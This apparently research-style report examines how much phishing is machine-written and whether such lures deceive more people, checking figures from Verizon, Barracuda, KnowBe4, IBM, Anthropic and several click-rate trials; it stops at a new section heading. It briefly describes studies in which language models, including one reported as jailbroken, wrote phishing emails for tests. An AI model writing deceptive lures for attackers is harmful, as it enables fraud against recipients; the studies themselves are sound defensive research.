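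Neither spam nor business email compromise is ordinary phishing, which made up most of the blocked attacks in Verizon's gateway data. Spam includes a lot of advertising that doesn't try to steal passwords, and business email compromise was only a small part of what those gateways blocked. This study therefore doesn't show what share of password-stealing emails is machine-written, and that share need not lie between 14% and 51%.

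People often quote the result more broadly. *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (OECD, 2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a summary labelled "AI generated", extends it to "over half of all spam and malicious emails". Columbia's own announcement, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), applies the 51% figure only to spam. The OECD title also includes the word "Global", although most recipients in the dataset were in countries where English is widely spoken.

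The team also found that the emails the detector flagged were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than the rest, but were no more urgent. Wei Hao, the lead author, concludes in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and to remove errors and typos. The result for urgency is more informative than the result for polish, because a detector that partly relies on polished language will tend to flag polished emails.

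Some of the flagged spam consisted of reworded versions of the same message, so the machine-written share depends on whether one counts emails or scams. Suppose people wrote nine scams and sent each to 100 addresses, and a model reworded a tenth scam 900 times, with each version sent to one address. Half of the emails would be machine-written, but only one scam in ten would be. The share of emails matters more to someone who runs a mail filter, while the share of scams matters more to someone who wants to know how many criminals have adopted language models.

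### Where the 83% comes from

KnowBe4, which sells security training and email protection, published a far higher figure in 2025. Chen and colleagues cite KnowBe4 as finding that 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed "showed signs of AI use".

Detection errors can't plausibly explain the gap between KnowBe4's 82.6% and the 10% from Verizon's partner. If only 10% of KnowBe4's phishing emails were machine-written, a detector would have to wrongly flag about 81% of the human-written ones to reach 82.6%. If 82.6% of the partner's emails were also machine-written, its detector must have missed at least 88% of those. A detector with 80% recall, like the one assumed earlier, couldn't produce the 82.6% figure, because it would flag only 80% of emails even if a model had written all of them.

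The two companies must therefore have examined very different mail or counted different things, and the wording suggests the latter. "Signs of AI use" could include a subject line that a tool varied automatically or a human draft that a chatbot corrected. A related statistic in Security Magazine may be similarly broad. It reports that 76.4% of phishing campaigns were polymorphic, meaning that the attackers send many slightly different versions so that a filter can't block them all by recognising one. The magazine describes the variations as AI-generated, but a simple script can swap names, greetings and subject lines, and spammers were doing that long before ChatGPT. If such variation counts as a sign of AI, the reported share will almost inevitably be high.

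The table sets the 2025 estimates side by side.

| Origin of the mail | Type of email | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Verizon's partner | Malicious | Synthetically generated text | About 10% |
| Barracuda | Business email compromise | Text from a language model | At least 14% |
| Barracuda | Spam | Text from a language model | At least 51% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing | Signs of AI use | 82.6% |

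Of these, the Barracuda estimates deserve the most weight because the researchers checked their detectors against mail of known origin. The KnowBe4 figure is better read as an upper limit on any AI involvement than as the share of phishing that is machine-written.

### Newer figures, and old ones in new reports

Many of the figures that circulated in 2026 are older than they appear. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* covers an annual report by Kaseya, an IT software company, which describes malicious emails as AI-generated by default. Kaseya cited other industry research for the percentage, 83%. This may well be KnowBe4's earlier figure of 82.6%, rounded.

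ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives a still broader version of the claim. In a passage quoted by the email company AutoSPF, ENISA writes that AI-supported campaigns "reportedly" made up "more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide". The word "reportedly" suggests that the agency was repeating someone else's count. If that count also came from KnowBe4, a claim based on one company's data on phishing emails has been extended to all social engineering, including phone calls.

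The spam estimate was also still in use in February 2026, when an MIT Technology Review article cited the result for April 2025, as Barracuda (2026) notes on its website.

Verizon returned to the subject in the 2026 DBIR. In *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses*, written for the email security company Mimecast, Decarne reports that the volume of AI-assisted text in malicious emails has doubled compared with previous years. This could be a second doubling, to about 20%, or a restatement of the earlier one. The share may not have changed at all, because the volume of AI-assisted email would also double if all malicious email doubled. Decarne credits the data to Anthropic, probably by mistake. Anthropic describes the material it analysed with Verizon as records of accounts it had banned, which can't show what fraction of the world's malicious email is machine-written.

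### Mail that no filter caught

All the estimates from caught mail leave out every email that got through unnoticed, and correcting for detector error can't fix that omission.

This matters if filters catch human and machine-written lures at different rates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 malicious emails are machine-written, and the filter catches 95% of the human-written ones but only 80% of the machine-written ones. It catches 760 human-written emails and 160 machine-written ones, so a perfect authorship detector run on the caught emails would report a machine-written share of 17%, a little below the true 20%. However, half of the 80 emails that reach staff are machine-written.

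The bias can also go the other way. If the filter caught 99% of the machine-written emails, perhaps because many were near-copies, the machine-written share of caught mail would be about 21%, and only two of the 42 emails that got through would be machine-written. The share in caught mail is similar in both cases (17% and 21%), but the share in staff inboxes is 50% in the first case and 5% in the second.

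Changes in filtering can distort trends in the same way. If a vendor's filter gets better at catching machine-written spam, the machine-written share of the mail it catches goes up even if attackers haven't changed anything.

A vendor could check for this by running the same authorship detector on phishing that employees reported after delivery and on mail caught in the same month. The comparison would still leave out emails that fooled everyone, and people may report clumsy messages more readily than fluent ones. But a large difference in the machine-written share would suggest that caught mail does not represent what reaches the inbox.

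## Counts from victims, investigators and AI companies

Researchers can measure attackers' use of AI by asking breached organisations what the attacker did, and AI companies can search their own records for users who were preparing attacks. Both methods can find lures that no filter caught, and neither needs an authorship detector, but each has its own errors.

### IBM's survey of breached organisations

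The best-known victim figures come from a yearly study conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and sponsored and published by IBM. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Attackers had reportedly used AI in 16% of the breaches. Of those cases, 37% involved AI-generated phishing or other messages, and 35% involved deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people.

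*One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), IBM's press release about the next edition, reported that the AI-enabled share of malicious breaches rose 56%, to one in four. That edition covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026.

These organisations are not a random sample, and IBM warns against applying margins of error to the results. IBM believes its sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and the study leaves out very small and very large breaches. IBM counts an event as a breach if records were "potentially put at risk", whereas Verizon requires confirmed disclosure.

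### How a victim could know

Some uses of AI leave evidence that a victim can check. If a fake finance director approves a transfer on a video call, the real one can say afterwards that they weren't on it. If malicious software contacts a language model while it runs, an analyst may find the instruction in the code. A phishing email leaves no comparable evidence. The manufacturer in the payroll case would have only the same few sentences as an authorship detector. Unless the police or an AI company got in touch, it would have to judge by how polished the email seemed.

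The interviewees included chief executives and heads of finance as well as technical staff, and the organisations took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, so some of the answers are probably second-hand accounts of events from many months earlier. Verizon's analysts ask in the 2026 DBIR whether an organisation would notice that its attackers had used AI. Some respondents may have assumed that their attackers had used it, like the British organisations that DSIT interviewed.

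IBM doesn't report how many respondents were unsure whether attackers had used AI, though it reports that 11% were unsure whether they'd had an incident involving AI tools that staff used without approval. If respondents who didn't know had to choose between yes and no, some of the 16% may be guesses.

A rough check suggests that guessing is a real problem. If 37% of the AI cases involved AI-generated messages, those cases made up about 6% of all breaches. Phishing was the initial vector in 16% of breaches in the same study, so if every AI-generated message was a phishing email that let the attacker in, respondents attributed about 37% of phishing breaches to AI. At around the same time, Verizon's partner classed only about 10% of malicious email as machine-written. Machine-written lures might succeed much more often than others, or victims might assume that any well-written lure came from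 a chatbot, and IBM's data can't show which explanation is right.

### What the 56% rise compares

A rise from 16% to 25% is an increase of 56%, so IBM's growth figure almost certainly compares the shares in two consecutive editions. But IBM's blog post *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) says that "AI-driven attacks increased by 56%", which sounds like a count of attacks. A study of about 600 breached organisations each year can't show how many attacks took place. IBM also recruits a new sample for each edition, although it matches the organisations on characteristics such as industry and size.

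It is harder to tell what the two percentages are shares of. The 2025 report gives 16% of "data breaches", while the 2026 press release gives one in four "malicious breaches", a category that excludes breaches that began with human error or an IT failure. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), a release for British readers, instead says that more than one in four organisations reported AI-generated attacks. According to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), the 2026 figure covers organisations that had experienced a malicious attack. Malicious attacks caused 55% of breaches in the 2026 edition and 51% in the 2025 edition.

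The next table converts both figures into shares of all breaches under three readings, treating "one in four" as exactly 25%.

| What the published percentages are shares of | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All breaches in both years | 16% | 25% | +56% |
| Malicious breaches in both years | 8% | 14% | +69% |
| All breaches in 2025, malicious breaches in 2026 | 16% | 14% | −14% |

IBM presumably asked the same question of the same kind of organisation in both years, which would make the second reading the most likely. But the literal wording of the two editions fits the third, in which AI use fell slightly.

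Respondents may also have become more likely to attribute attacks to AI, because they heard much more about AI-assisted attacks in 2026 than in 2025. That would raise the share even if attackers had changed nothing.

For email, the breakdown by type of attack is more useful than the total. In the 2026 edition, 45% of the AI-enabled attacks involved deepfake impersonation, 19% malware and 17% phishing, according to IBM's British release. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 19% for phishing. If IBM used the same base in both years, AI-generated phishing fell from 5.9% (37% of 16%) to 4.3% (17% of 25%), or to 4.8% using the law firm's figure, while deepfakes doubled from 5.6% to 11.3%.

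So the growth that IBM reports came from faked voices and faces and malware, while AI-generated phishing appears to have become less common among the breaches it studied. This is weak evidence of a real decline. If the base is malicious breaches, 17% of the AI cases in 2026 is only about 14 organisations. The 2025 category also included "other communication", which may have covered more than phishing. Still, the 56% figure is not evidence of growth in machine-written email.

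### Anthropic's banned accounts

AI companies can tell whether an attacker used a model. For the 2026 DBIR, Anthropic supplied data on 793 actors it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. Its analysts matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Verizon reports that phishing accounted for 44% of the techniques for getting into an organisation, and the exploitation of software flaws for 32%.

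The 44% must be a share of techniques rather than attackers, because Verizon's total for this breakdown, 837, is more than the number of actors. One actor can contribute several techniques. Phishing accounts for about 370 of the 837. Those 370 are just under 4% of the 9,897 observations of techniques of all kinds that Verizon charts from the same data. Most of the AI assistance that Anthropic recorded was for something other than phishing.

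The 370 observations also aren't a count of lures that Claude wrote. Verizon says the data includes actors who had the model write code for a technique as well as actors who had it carry the technique out. A bulk-email script could therefore count as phishing even if a person wrote the message.

This data includes attackers only if they chose Claude, attracted Anthropic's attention and left enough detail for the analysts to classify, so it probably over-represents some kinds of attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's own longer analysis, reports that 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Someone who only wants an email about a payroll change has little reason to open a programming tool, and the request may look like ordinary office work.

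Suppose 1,000 people use a model to write phishing lures and 100 use it to write malware. If the company detects 5% of the first group and 60% of the second, its records will contain 50 lure writers and 60 malware writers. Malware will look like the more common use, although lure writers outnumber malware writers ten to one. The real detection rates are unknown, and Anthropic can't calculate them from the accounts it found.

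Attackers who don't use Claude are missing from the data. The 44% describes what a selected group of Claude users sought help with, so it can't be converted into a share of the world's phishing, or even of the phishing that people write with Claude.

### Why the June report has 832 accounts

Anthropic's own analysis, published in June 2026, covers 832 accounts, compared with 793 in the data Verizon received. Guru and colleagues explain in a footnote that Verizon received 11 months of data, which they extended to 12 for their own report. The difference of 39 accounts reflects the longer period and doesn't show whether misuse is growing. If anything, 39 accounts in the added month would suggest a slowdown, since the first 11 months averaged 72 each.

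The 832 are also only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in that period. The analysts chose those with enough detail to match to the catalogue, so both totals depend partly on how much the company could find out about each case.

Guru and colleagues found that phishing fell by 8.6% from the first half of the year to the second, while the use of Claude to look for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. In *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers are applying AI at later stages of an attack.

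That is plausible, but the fall in phishing has other possible explanations. Attackers may have moved their lure writing to cheaper models, or Anthropic may have become better at finding intruders already inside a network. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to a related trend, the rise in the share of actors they rate as medium risk or higher. A change in which actors the company catches could also have changed the share of phishing.

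### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI and Google have mostly described individual cases. These show that attackers use models to write phishing lures, but not how often. OpenAI's 2025 account of ChatGPT users linked to known hacking groups is typical. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. One Iranian group, APT42, used it to produce phishing material, including text tailored to an American defence organisation.

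Such cases are strong evidence that a particular group used a model. Google could see the requests and had independent reasons to link the accounts to APT42, so there is little doubt that the group used Gemini to prepare lures. This evidence doesn't show what fraction of the group's emails came from Gemini or how many recipients believed them.

Microsoft provides AI tools but also handles the emails themselves. In August 2025 it detected a phishing campaign with an attachment whose code its analysis tool classed as probably machine-written, because the code was wordy and needlessly complicated. A detector that checks only the email's wording would miss this evidence of AI use. Microsoft's most quoted figure on AI and phishing compares click rates, which measure how well lures work and can't be used to estimate how many there are.

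### Where the agencies' figures come from

Public bodies have nothing to sell, but their two most striking statements on this subject appear to be broadened versions of industry figures. The OECD's came from Barracuda's 51% for spam and, judging by the similar numbers, ENISA's probably came from KnowBe4's 82.6% for phishing.

If the figures of about 80% in an ENISA report, 83% from Kaseya and 82.6% from KnowBe4 all go back to KnowBe4, they are a single measurement, and their agreement doesn't make it more reliable. Readers could then mistake them for separate measurements by three organisations.

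### How figures change in retelling

Verizon reported that machine-written text in malicious email had doubled over two years, from around 5% to 10%. CIO Dive, a trade publication, gave the period as one year. That change raises the implied annual growth rate from about 41% to 100%. Projecting the 10% forward by a year therefore gives 20% instead of 14%.

Decarne's article for Mimecast credits the doubling to Anthropic's data, but it was Verizon's finding. The error could have come from the 2026 DBIR, which gives Anthropic's 44% for phishing and then says that this "lines up with some of our previous results from last year", meaning the doubling. A hurried reader could easily attribute both figures to Anthropic. Because Verizon was recalling its earlier result and reported no new measurement, the passage is not evidence that the share doubled a second time, to about 20%.

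Verizon slightly loosened its own claim. In 2025 it described the text as synthetically generated, but in 2026 it used the broader term "AI-assisted" and referred to "the previous years" instead of two years.

Some headlines made a more serious error by describing the 31% of breaches that began with an exploited software flaw as "AI-related". The 31% covers every breach in which a software flaw was the first known way in, whether or not the attacker used AI. Verizon does discuss attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws, and the 32% for exploitation in Anthropic's data is close enough to 31% that the two figures could be confused.

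Attackers often don't need AI to find a flaw, because many of the flaws they use have been public for years. Verizon examined a US government list of flaws known to be exploited, and identified a group that it saw being exploited on 96% of days, on average. Only 20% of that group had entered the public register in 2024 or 2025. Attackers might still use a model to write the code that exploits an old flaw, but the breach data doesn't record whether they did.

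Within weeks, three publications had described IBM's 2026 figures in ways that changed their meaning. KnowBe4's *One-Quarter of Breaches Are Enabled by AI-Driven Attacks* (2026) dropped the word "malicious" from IBM's 25% figure. If IBM's base is malicious breaches, that figure equals roughly 14% of all breaches. FM magazine made the same omission in the line below its headline, although its article states the base correctly. Security Management described IBM's 45% figure for deepfake impersonation as social engineering with generative AI, a category that would normally include phishing emails. Readers could therefore mistake 45% for the phishing figure, which was 17%.

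Two publications also misreported IBM's cost figures. IBM put the average breach at $4.99 million, up from $4.44 million, and the average AI-enabled breach at $6 million. Security Management reported $6 million as the average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the previous year's figure, which turned a 12% increase into a 20% one. Claims Journal (2026) gave the correct average but wrote that AI-driven attacks had raised it by about $1 million. The average rose by only $0.55 million, and the $1 million is the gap between the average AI-enabled breach and the average for all breaches.

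That gap also doesn't show that AI made the attacks more expensive, because some of the extra cost may reflect which industries the attackers chose. IBM found the highest concentration of AI-driven attacks in financial services and energy, where the average breach cost $6.3 million and $5.2 million respectively. In the 2025 edition, breaches in which attackers used AI cost $4.49 million, hardly more than the overall average.

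All of these retellings except Mimecast's mistaken attribution made AI look more important or its growth look faster. They are only a handful of cases, but the pattern is easy to explain, because writers who shorten a sentence tend to cut the qualification and keep the number.

### What each kind of source can observe

Commercial interest is another reason to check a high figure against its source. IBM sells AI and automation tools for security, and in the press release that announced the one-in-four figure, it also reported that companies using such tools cut breach costs by almost $2 million. KnowBe4 sells training against the attacks it describes. An AI company's interests are more mixed, because a long list of banned accounts shows both that it watches its users and that criminals find its product useful.

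A high figure can be accurate even if its publisher benefits from it. Verizon also sells security services, yet it concluded from Anthropic's data that attackers were mainly using AI to automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted techniques it examined were rare, meaning that at most one known malicious program or hacking tool uses each of them.

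The table compares the kinds of evidence on machine-written lures, including the email scans behind the estimates from Barracuda and Verizon's partner.

| Source | What it observes | What it misses | Who gains from a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | What breached organisations believe happened | Reliable evidence of who or what wrote an email | Sponsors that sell security products |
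| Breach investigations | How attackers got in, when traces survive | Usually any sign of AI use, and attacks that failed | Firms that sell investigations and security services |
| AI companies' records | Requests from users they detected | Undetected users, other models, and most results of the attacks | Companies that want to show vigilance, though it also exposes misuse |
| Scans of caught email | The text of messages that filters stopped | Lures that nobody noticed, and certainty about authorship | Vendors of email security |
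| Agency reports | Often other organisations' findings | Sometimes the original definition and base | Agencies seeking attention or funding, though less directly |

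## Whether machine-written lures deceive more people

Researchers can test how many people fall for machine-written lures by sending harmless ones and recording the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link. This measures deception more directly than counting lures does. In the best-known comparison, AI-written emails had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In larger trials, emails from language models have mostly done about as well as comparable emails from people, and in one case much worse. Meanwhile, phishing's share of breaches has hardly changed.

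### The trial behind the 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people in and around universities for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), offering each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

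| Group | Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Control | Adapted spam that mentioned a research seminar | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human expert | One email for the whole group, offering research posts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI | A separate email for each person, written by a model | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human edits | The same, after a person had checked it | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The control and AI emails differed in much more than authorship. The researchers made the control email by toning down spam from their own inboxes until ordinary email programs accepted it. The AI emails were spear phishing, phishing tailored to a particular person. A program searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile of their projects and collaborators, and had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email to match. The tailoring alone could have raised the click rate.

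The human-expert group had a 54% click rate without a language model. Everyone in it received the same human-written email, which invited students from any discipline to join a research project. The email did as well as the individually tailored AI emails, probably because the participants were mostly students and researchers. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email like this to do worse with a larger, more varied audience.

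They conclude that the AI performed "on par with human experts". With about 25 people in each group, however, the 95% margin on the difference is about 28 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a sizeable advantage for either side. The click rates may also be too low for people who read the emails, since 41 of the 101 participants neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week and may not have read the emails.

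Human-written emails drew clearly more clicks in an earlier trial with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, report that the trial's highest click rates were 44% for emails from GPT-4 and 79% for emails that people wrote with psychological techniques. Heiding and colleagues attribute the later parity to better models. But the AI rate rose by only ten points between the two trials, while the human rate fell by 25. The participants and emails also differed, so the parity may be due as much to a weaker human email as to a stronger model.

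### The same figure in Microsoft's report

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* gives no source for the 54% and 12% click rates. In the same paragraph, it cites the trial by Heiding and colleagues for the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The two click rates, the phrase "AI-automated" and the 50-fold estimate all match that trial, so the comparison almost certainly comes from it.

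The comparison rests on 17 clicks among 52 people, though readers could easily assume that Microsoft measured the click rates itself, since it screens billions of emails a day. Microsoft also described the 12% as the rate for "standard attempts", although it came from a single adapted spam email. In a shorter summary, Microsoft placed the 54% next to a figure from its own monitoring of 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* then generalized the result, stating that AI-generated phishing is 4.5 times more likely to fool recipients.

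### Human and machine writers with the same information

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial as part of phishing training for the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They searched the web for each employee's email address. Of the 4,010 employees with results, 3,310 received a personalised email that language models had written from what the search found. Another 100, chosen at random, received personalised emails written by a senior security researcher, who had the same information and the same set of invented senders, and spent seven minutes on each person. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

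| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the personalised AI emails, which is the share of emails sent. The table uses delivered emails throughout.

For generic phishing, the difference between the human and AI emails is small enough to be due to chance. This comparison is only a rough test of whether authorship matters, because the emails were also about different things. The AI email was an invitation to a survey, while the human-written one was a password-reset message much like those in the university's earlier training.

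The personalised emails make a better test, because both writers had the same facts about each recipient. The human-written ones had more than twice the click rate. Even with only 99 recipients, the 95% range for the human rate is about 17% to 34%, well above the AI rate. However, the AI emails came from a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for the team to run on its own hardware. A stronger model might have matched the researcher, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the experts in the trial by Heiding and colleagues. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so neither trial shows what the best current models can do.

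Czybik and colleagues also report that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the effect of personalisation, because everyone who received a personalised email had information about them online, while most recipients of generic emails did not, and employees with such information behaved differently from those without it. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had information online. In that group, about 7% clicked on the AI-written email and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with these rates, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

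Lures based on more information about a person didn't get more clicks. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of personalised AI emails, compared with over 12% for those with shorter profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that, given a long profile, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also receive more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

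Other large trials suggest that AI-written lures deceive people about as often as human-written ones. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested 9,129 participants with emails that appeared to come from inside a university. According to Czybik and colleagues, the AI-written lures could match human-written ones. They also report that in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (2025), by Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, AI-written emails beat traditional phishing in some cases and reached click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

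Studies that ask people for their opinions of emails can make AI-written lures look more deceptive than they are. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real spear phishing. The real emails came from a database of reported phishing, so someone had already recognized each of them as phishing. A fairer comparison would include real lures that nobody noticed, but those are hard to collect.

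### What a click shows

Most attacks need more than a click to succeed. In the payroll case, the clerk also had to type a password. Some people who open a link will notice the strange web address and leave, and others may click out of curiosity.

Heiding and colleagues did not measure what happened after the click, so they estimated attackers' profits using conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. At the median rate, 1,000 emails with a 54% click rate would yield about 13 paying victims. The 50-fold increase in profitability that Microsoft quoted depends on such assumptions.

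The wording of results can hide the difference between clicking a link and losing a password or money. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written phishing "successfully compromised" 11% of the older people in the study. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people clicked. The links led to a page that explained the study, so nobody lost a password or any money.

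That study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI deceives older people more often than human scammers do. Eight of the successful lures came from Meta's model, but the emails also differed in what they offered (one promised free coffee), so this count doesn't reliably rank the models. Heiding and Lermen note that the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within days, which may have made them more cautious.

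For similar reasons, click rates from different trials shouldn't be compared directly. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up to receive emails, whereas TU Braunschweig had told its staff a week earlier to expect a phishing exercise. The university also let the test emails bypass its spam filter. The 54% and 10.4% click rates are useful for comparing lures within each trial, but neither is an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed.

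### Phishing's flat share of breaches

Verizon's breach data is less alarming than the 54% figure. Phishing was the first known step in about 15–16% of breaches in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the DBIR, while machine-written lures were becoming more common. Verizon infers that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations.

Analysts can't calculate how often phishing succeeds from the share or number of breaches that began with it, though, because they would also need to know how many lures reached employees. At 15%, about 1,480 of the 9,891 breaches behind the earlier figure would have begun with phishing, compared with about 3,200 of the 20,023 behind the later figure, at 16%. The number more than doubled, but so did the total number of breaches, and Verizon had added contributors and collected more cases in bulk.

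The share could also have stayed flat because another kind of attack grew. Software flaws were the first step in 20% of breaches in the earlier edition and 31% in the later one. Among the remaining breaches, phishing's share rose from 19–20% to 23%. That rise may reflect changes in data collection, but the flat share is compatible with some growth in phishing.

A simple model shows how large an effect the flat share could hide. Suppose phishing starts 16% of breaches when people write all the lures. Attackers then have a language model write a share *a* of them, and each machine-written lure is *m* times as likely to lead to a breach. If nothing else changes, the number of phishing breaches is multiplied by

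f = 1 − a + (a × m)

and phishing's new share of all breaches, in per cent, is

100 × 16f / (84 + 16f)

| Machine-written share of lures | 1.5 times as successful | 2 times | 4.5 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 16.7% | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 19.2% | 22.2% | 34.4% |
| 83% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 42.7% |

If a tenth of lures are machine-written, even doubling their success would add only 1.3 points to phishing's share of breaches, an increase that a change in the mix of contributors could easily hide. The flat share is better evidence against the most alarming combination of published figures. If 83% of phishing were machine-written and worked 4.5 times as well, phishing would start about 43% of breaches. At least one of those two figures evidently doesn't apply to breaches at organisations, unless some other change has cancelled out most of the effect.

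Verizon's inference is therefore reasonable if it means that AI hasn't caused a large increase in successful phishing against organisations. The data is too coarse to rule out a modest increase.

### Other explanations for the flat share

Filters could be blocking much of the extra mail. If attackers use a model to send twice as many lures, but the additional ones use links and servers that filters already recognise, employees may see few of them. The filters would probably have to rely on signals other than wording, since Czybik and colleagues found that the filter at TU Braunschweig flagged only one of the 3,949 emails in their test.

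Alternatively, attackers may use models mainly to save work. Czybik and colleagues' system produced a personalised email in about 45 seconds for less than $0.03, while the human researcher needed seven minutes. At the click rates in that trial, the AI system cost about 30 cents per click, while the researcher would spend almost half an hour per click. An attacker could therefore prefer AI even though its emails were less persuasive. If attackers send the same number of lures with less labour, the number of breaches won't change.

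If attackers use the savings from machine-written lures to send more personalised lures, breaches should eventually rise unless other defences, such as a second login check, hold. The benefit to attackers would appear in clicks or stolen passwords before it appeared in breach reports.

Some of the harm may also fall on private individuals, whom the DBIR doesn't cover. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. They also cite data from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, showing that this age group's reports of high-loss impersonation scams more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. That growth began before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain all of it. Still, a flat share of breaches at organisations is no evidence that AI has had little effect on fraud against individuals.

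Even within organisations, a lure can succeed without causing a breach as Verizon defines it, for instance when an accountant pays a fake invoice but no data leaks.

### What training achieves

If some lures are becoming more convincing, one response is to train employees to recognise them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment on such training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They studied both the annual security course and embedded training, which gives people advice after they fall for a simulated lure.

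Ho and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training offer "limited value". UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that they found no significant relationship between recently taking the annual course and falling for a lure. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* puts the overall reduction in phishing failures at 1.7%. Training prevented about 17 failures per 1,000 lures if that figure means percentage points, and fewer if it is a relative reduction.

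SC Magazine UK reports that 56% of employees clicked on at least one link over the whole experiment. This figure makes employees look more susceptible than they were, because they had many chances to click. If every employee received all ten lures and had the same chance of clicking on each, a click rate of about 8% per lure would produce the 56%.

One reply is that many employees barely looked at the training. According to HR Dive, about 75% spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging with the material. The experiment therefore measured training as a large employer delivers it, and may not show what attentive employees could learn. Mirian similarly says the results suggest that such training programs are ineffective "in their current form".

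Earlier studies disagreed, and some found remarkable improvements. Christian Dameff, another member of the team, told SC Media that many of these studies were controlled laboratory tests, often with graduate students. People who have just had a lesson and know that a test is coming may do much better than employees on a busy day. A study at another workplace also supports the San Diego result. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated this kind of experiment with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and concluded that the training does not work.

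These trials tested training rather than people's ability to recognise machine-written text, and that ability may not matter much. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, participants who were suspicious of an email most often mentioned its sender. Using a language model to remove spelling mistakes doesn't give an attacker control of a colleague's real address.

An attacker may need only one person to make a mistake. If a lure with a 2% click rate reaches all 200 people in a company, and each decides independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one will click. Lowering the click rate by a point or two helps, but a company can't rely on every employee catching every lure. It can more reasonably expect somebody to report the lure.

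### Phone and text lures

Verizon's 2026 DBIR also reports that simulated lures by phone and text message had a 40% higher success rate than those by email. The median rates were about 2% and 1.4%, a difference of roughly six people in every 1,000.

The email median comes from 8,395 campaigns and the phone median from only 35. Even if those 35 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the 12th-lowest result to the 24th-lowest. The sample probably isn't random, since companies that test their staff by phone may differ from those that only send emails. Email and phone campaigns may also count different actions as success, such as clicking a link or giving information to a caller.

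Phone lures plausibly work better, because a caller can respond to doubts and most training focuses on email. But with so few campaigns, the 40% is a weak estimate of the difference. Verizon compared channels, not human and machine writers, so the result also doesn't show that AI makes lures more persuasive.

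## How text-based phishing detectors work and which cues machine writing removes

Some employees will click on almost any lure, so companies rely on mail filters to stop most phishing before delivery. The part of a filter that judges wording compares each new email with emails that people have labelled as phishing or legitimate. This works only while new lures resemble old ones, and a language model can remove some resemblances far more easily than others.

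### From email to word list

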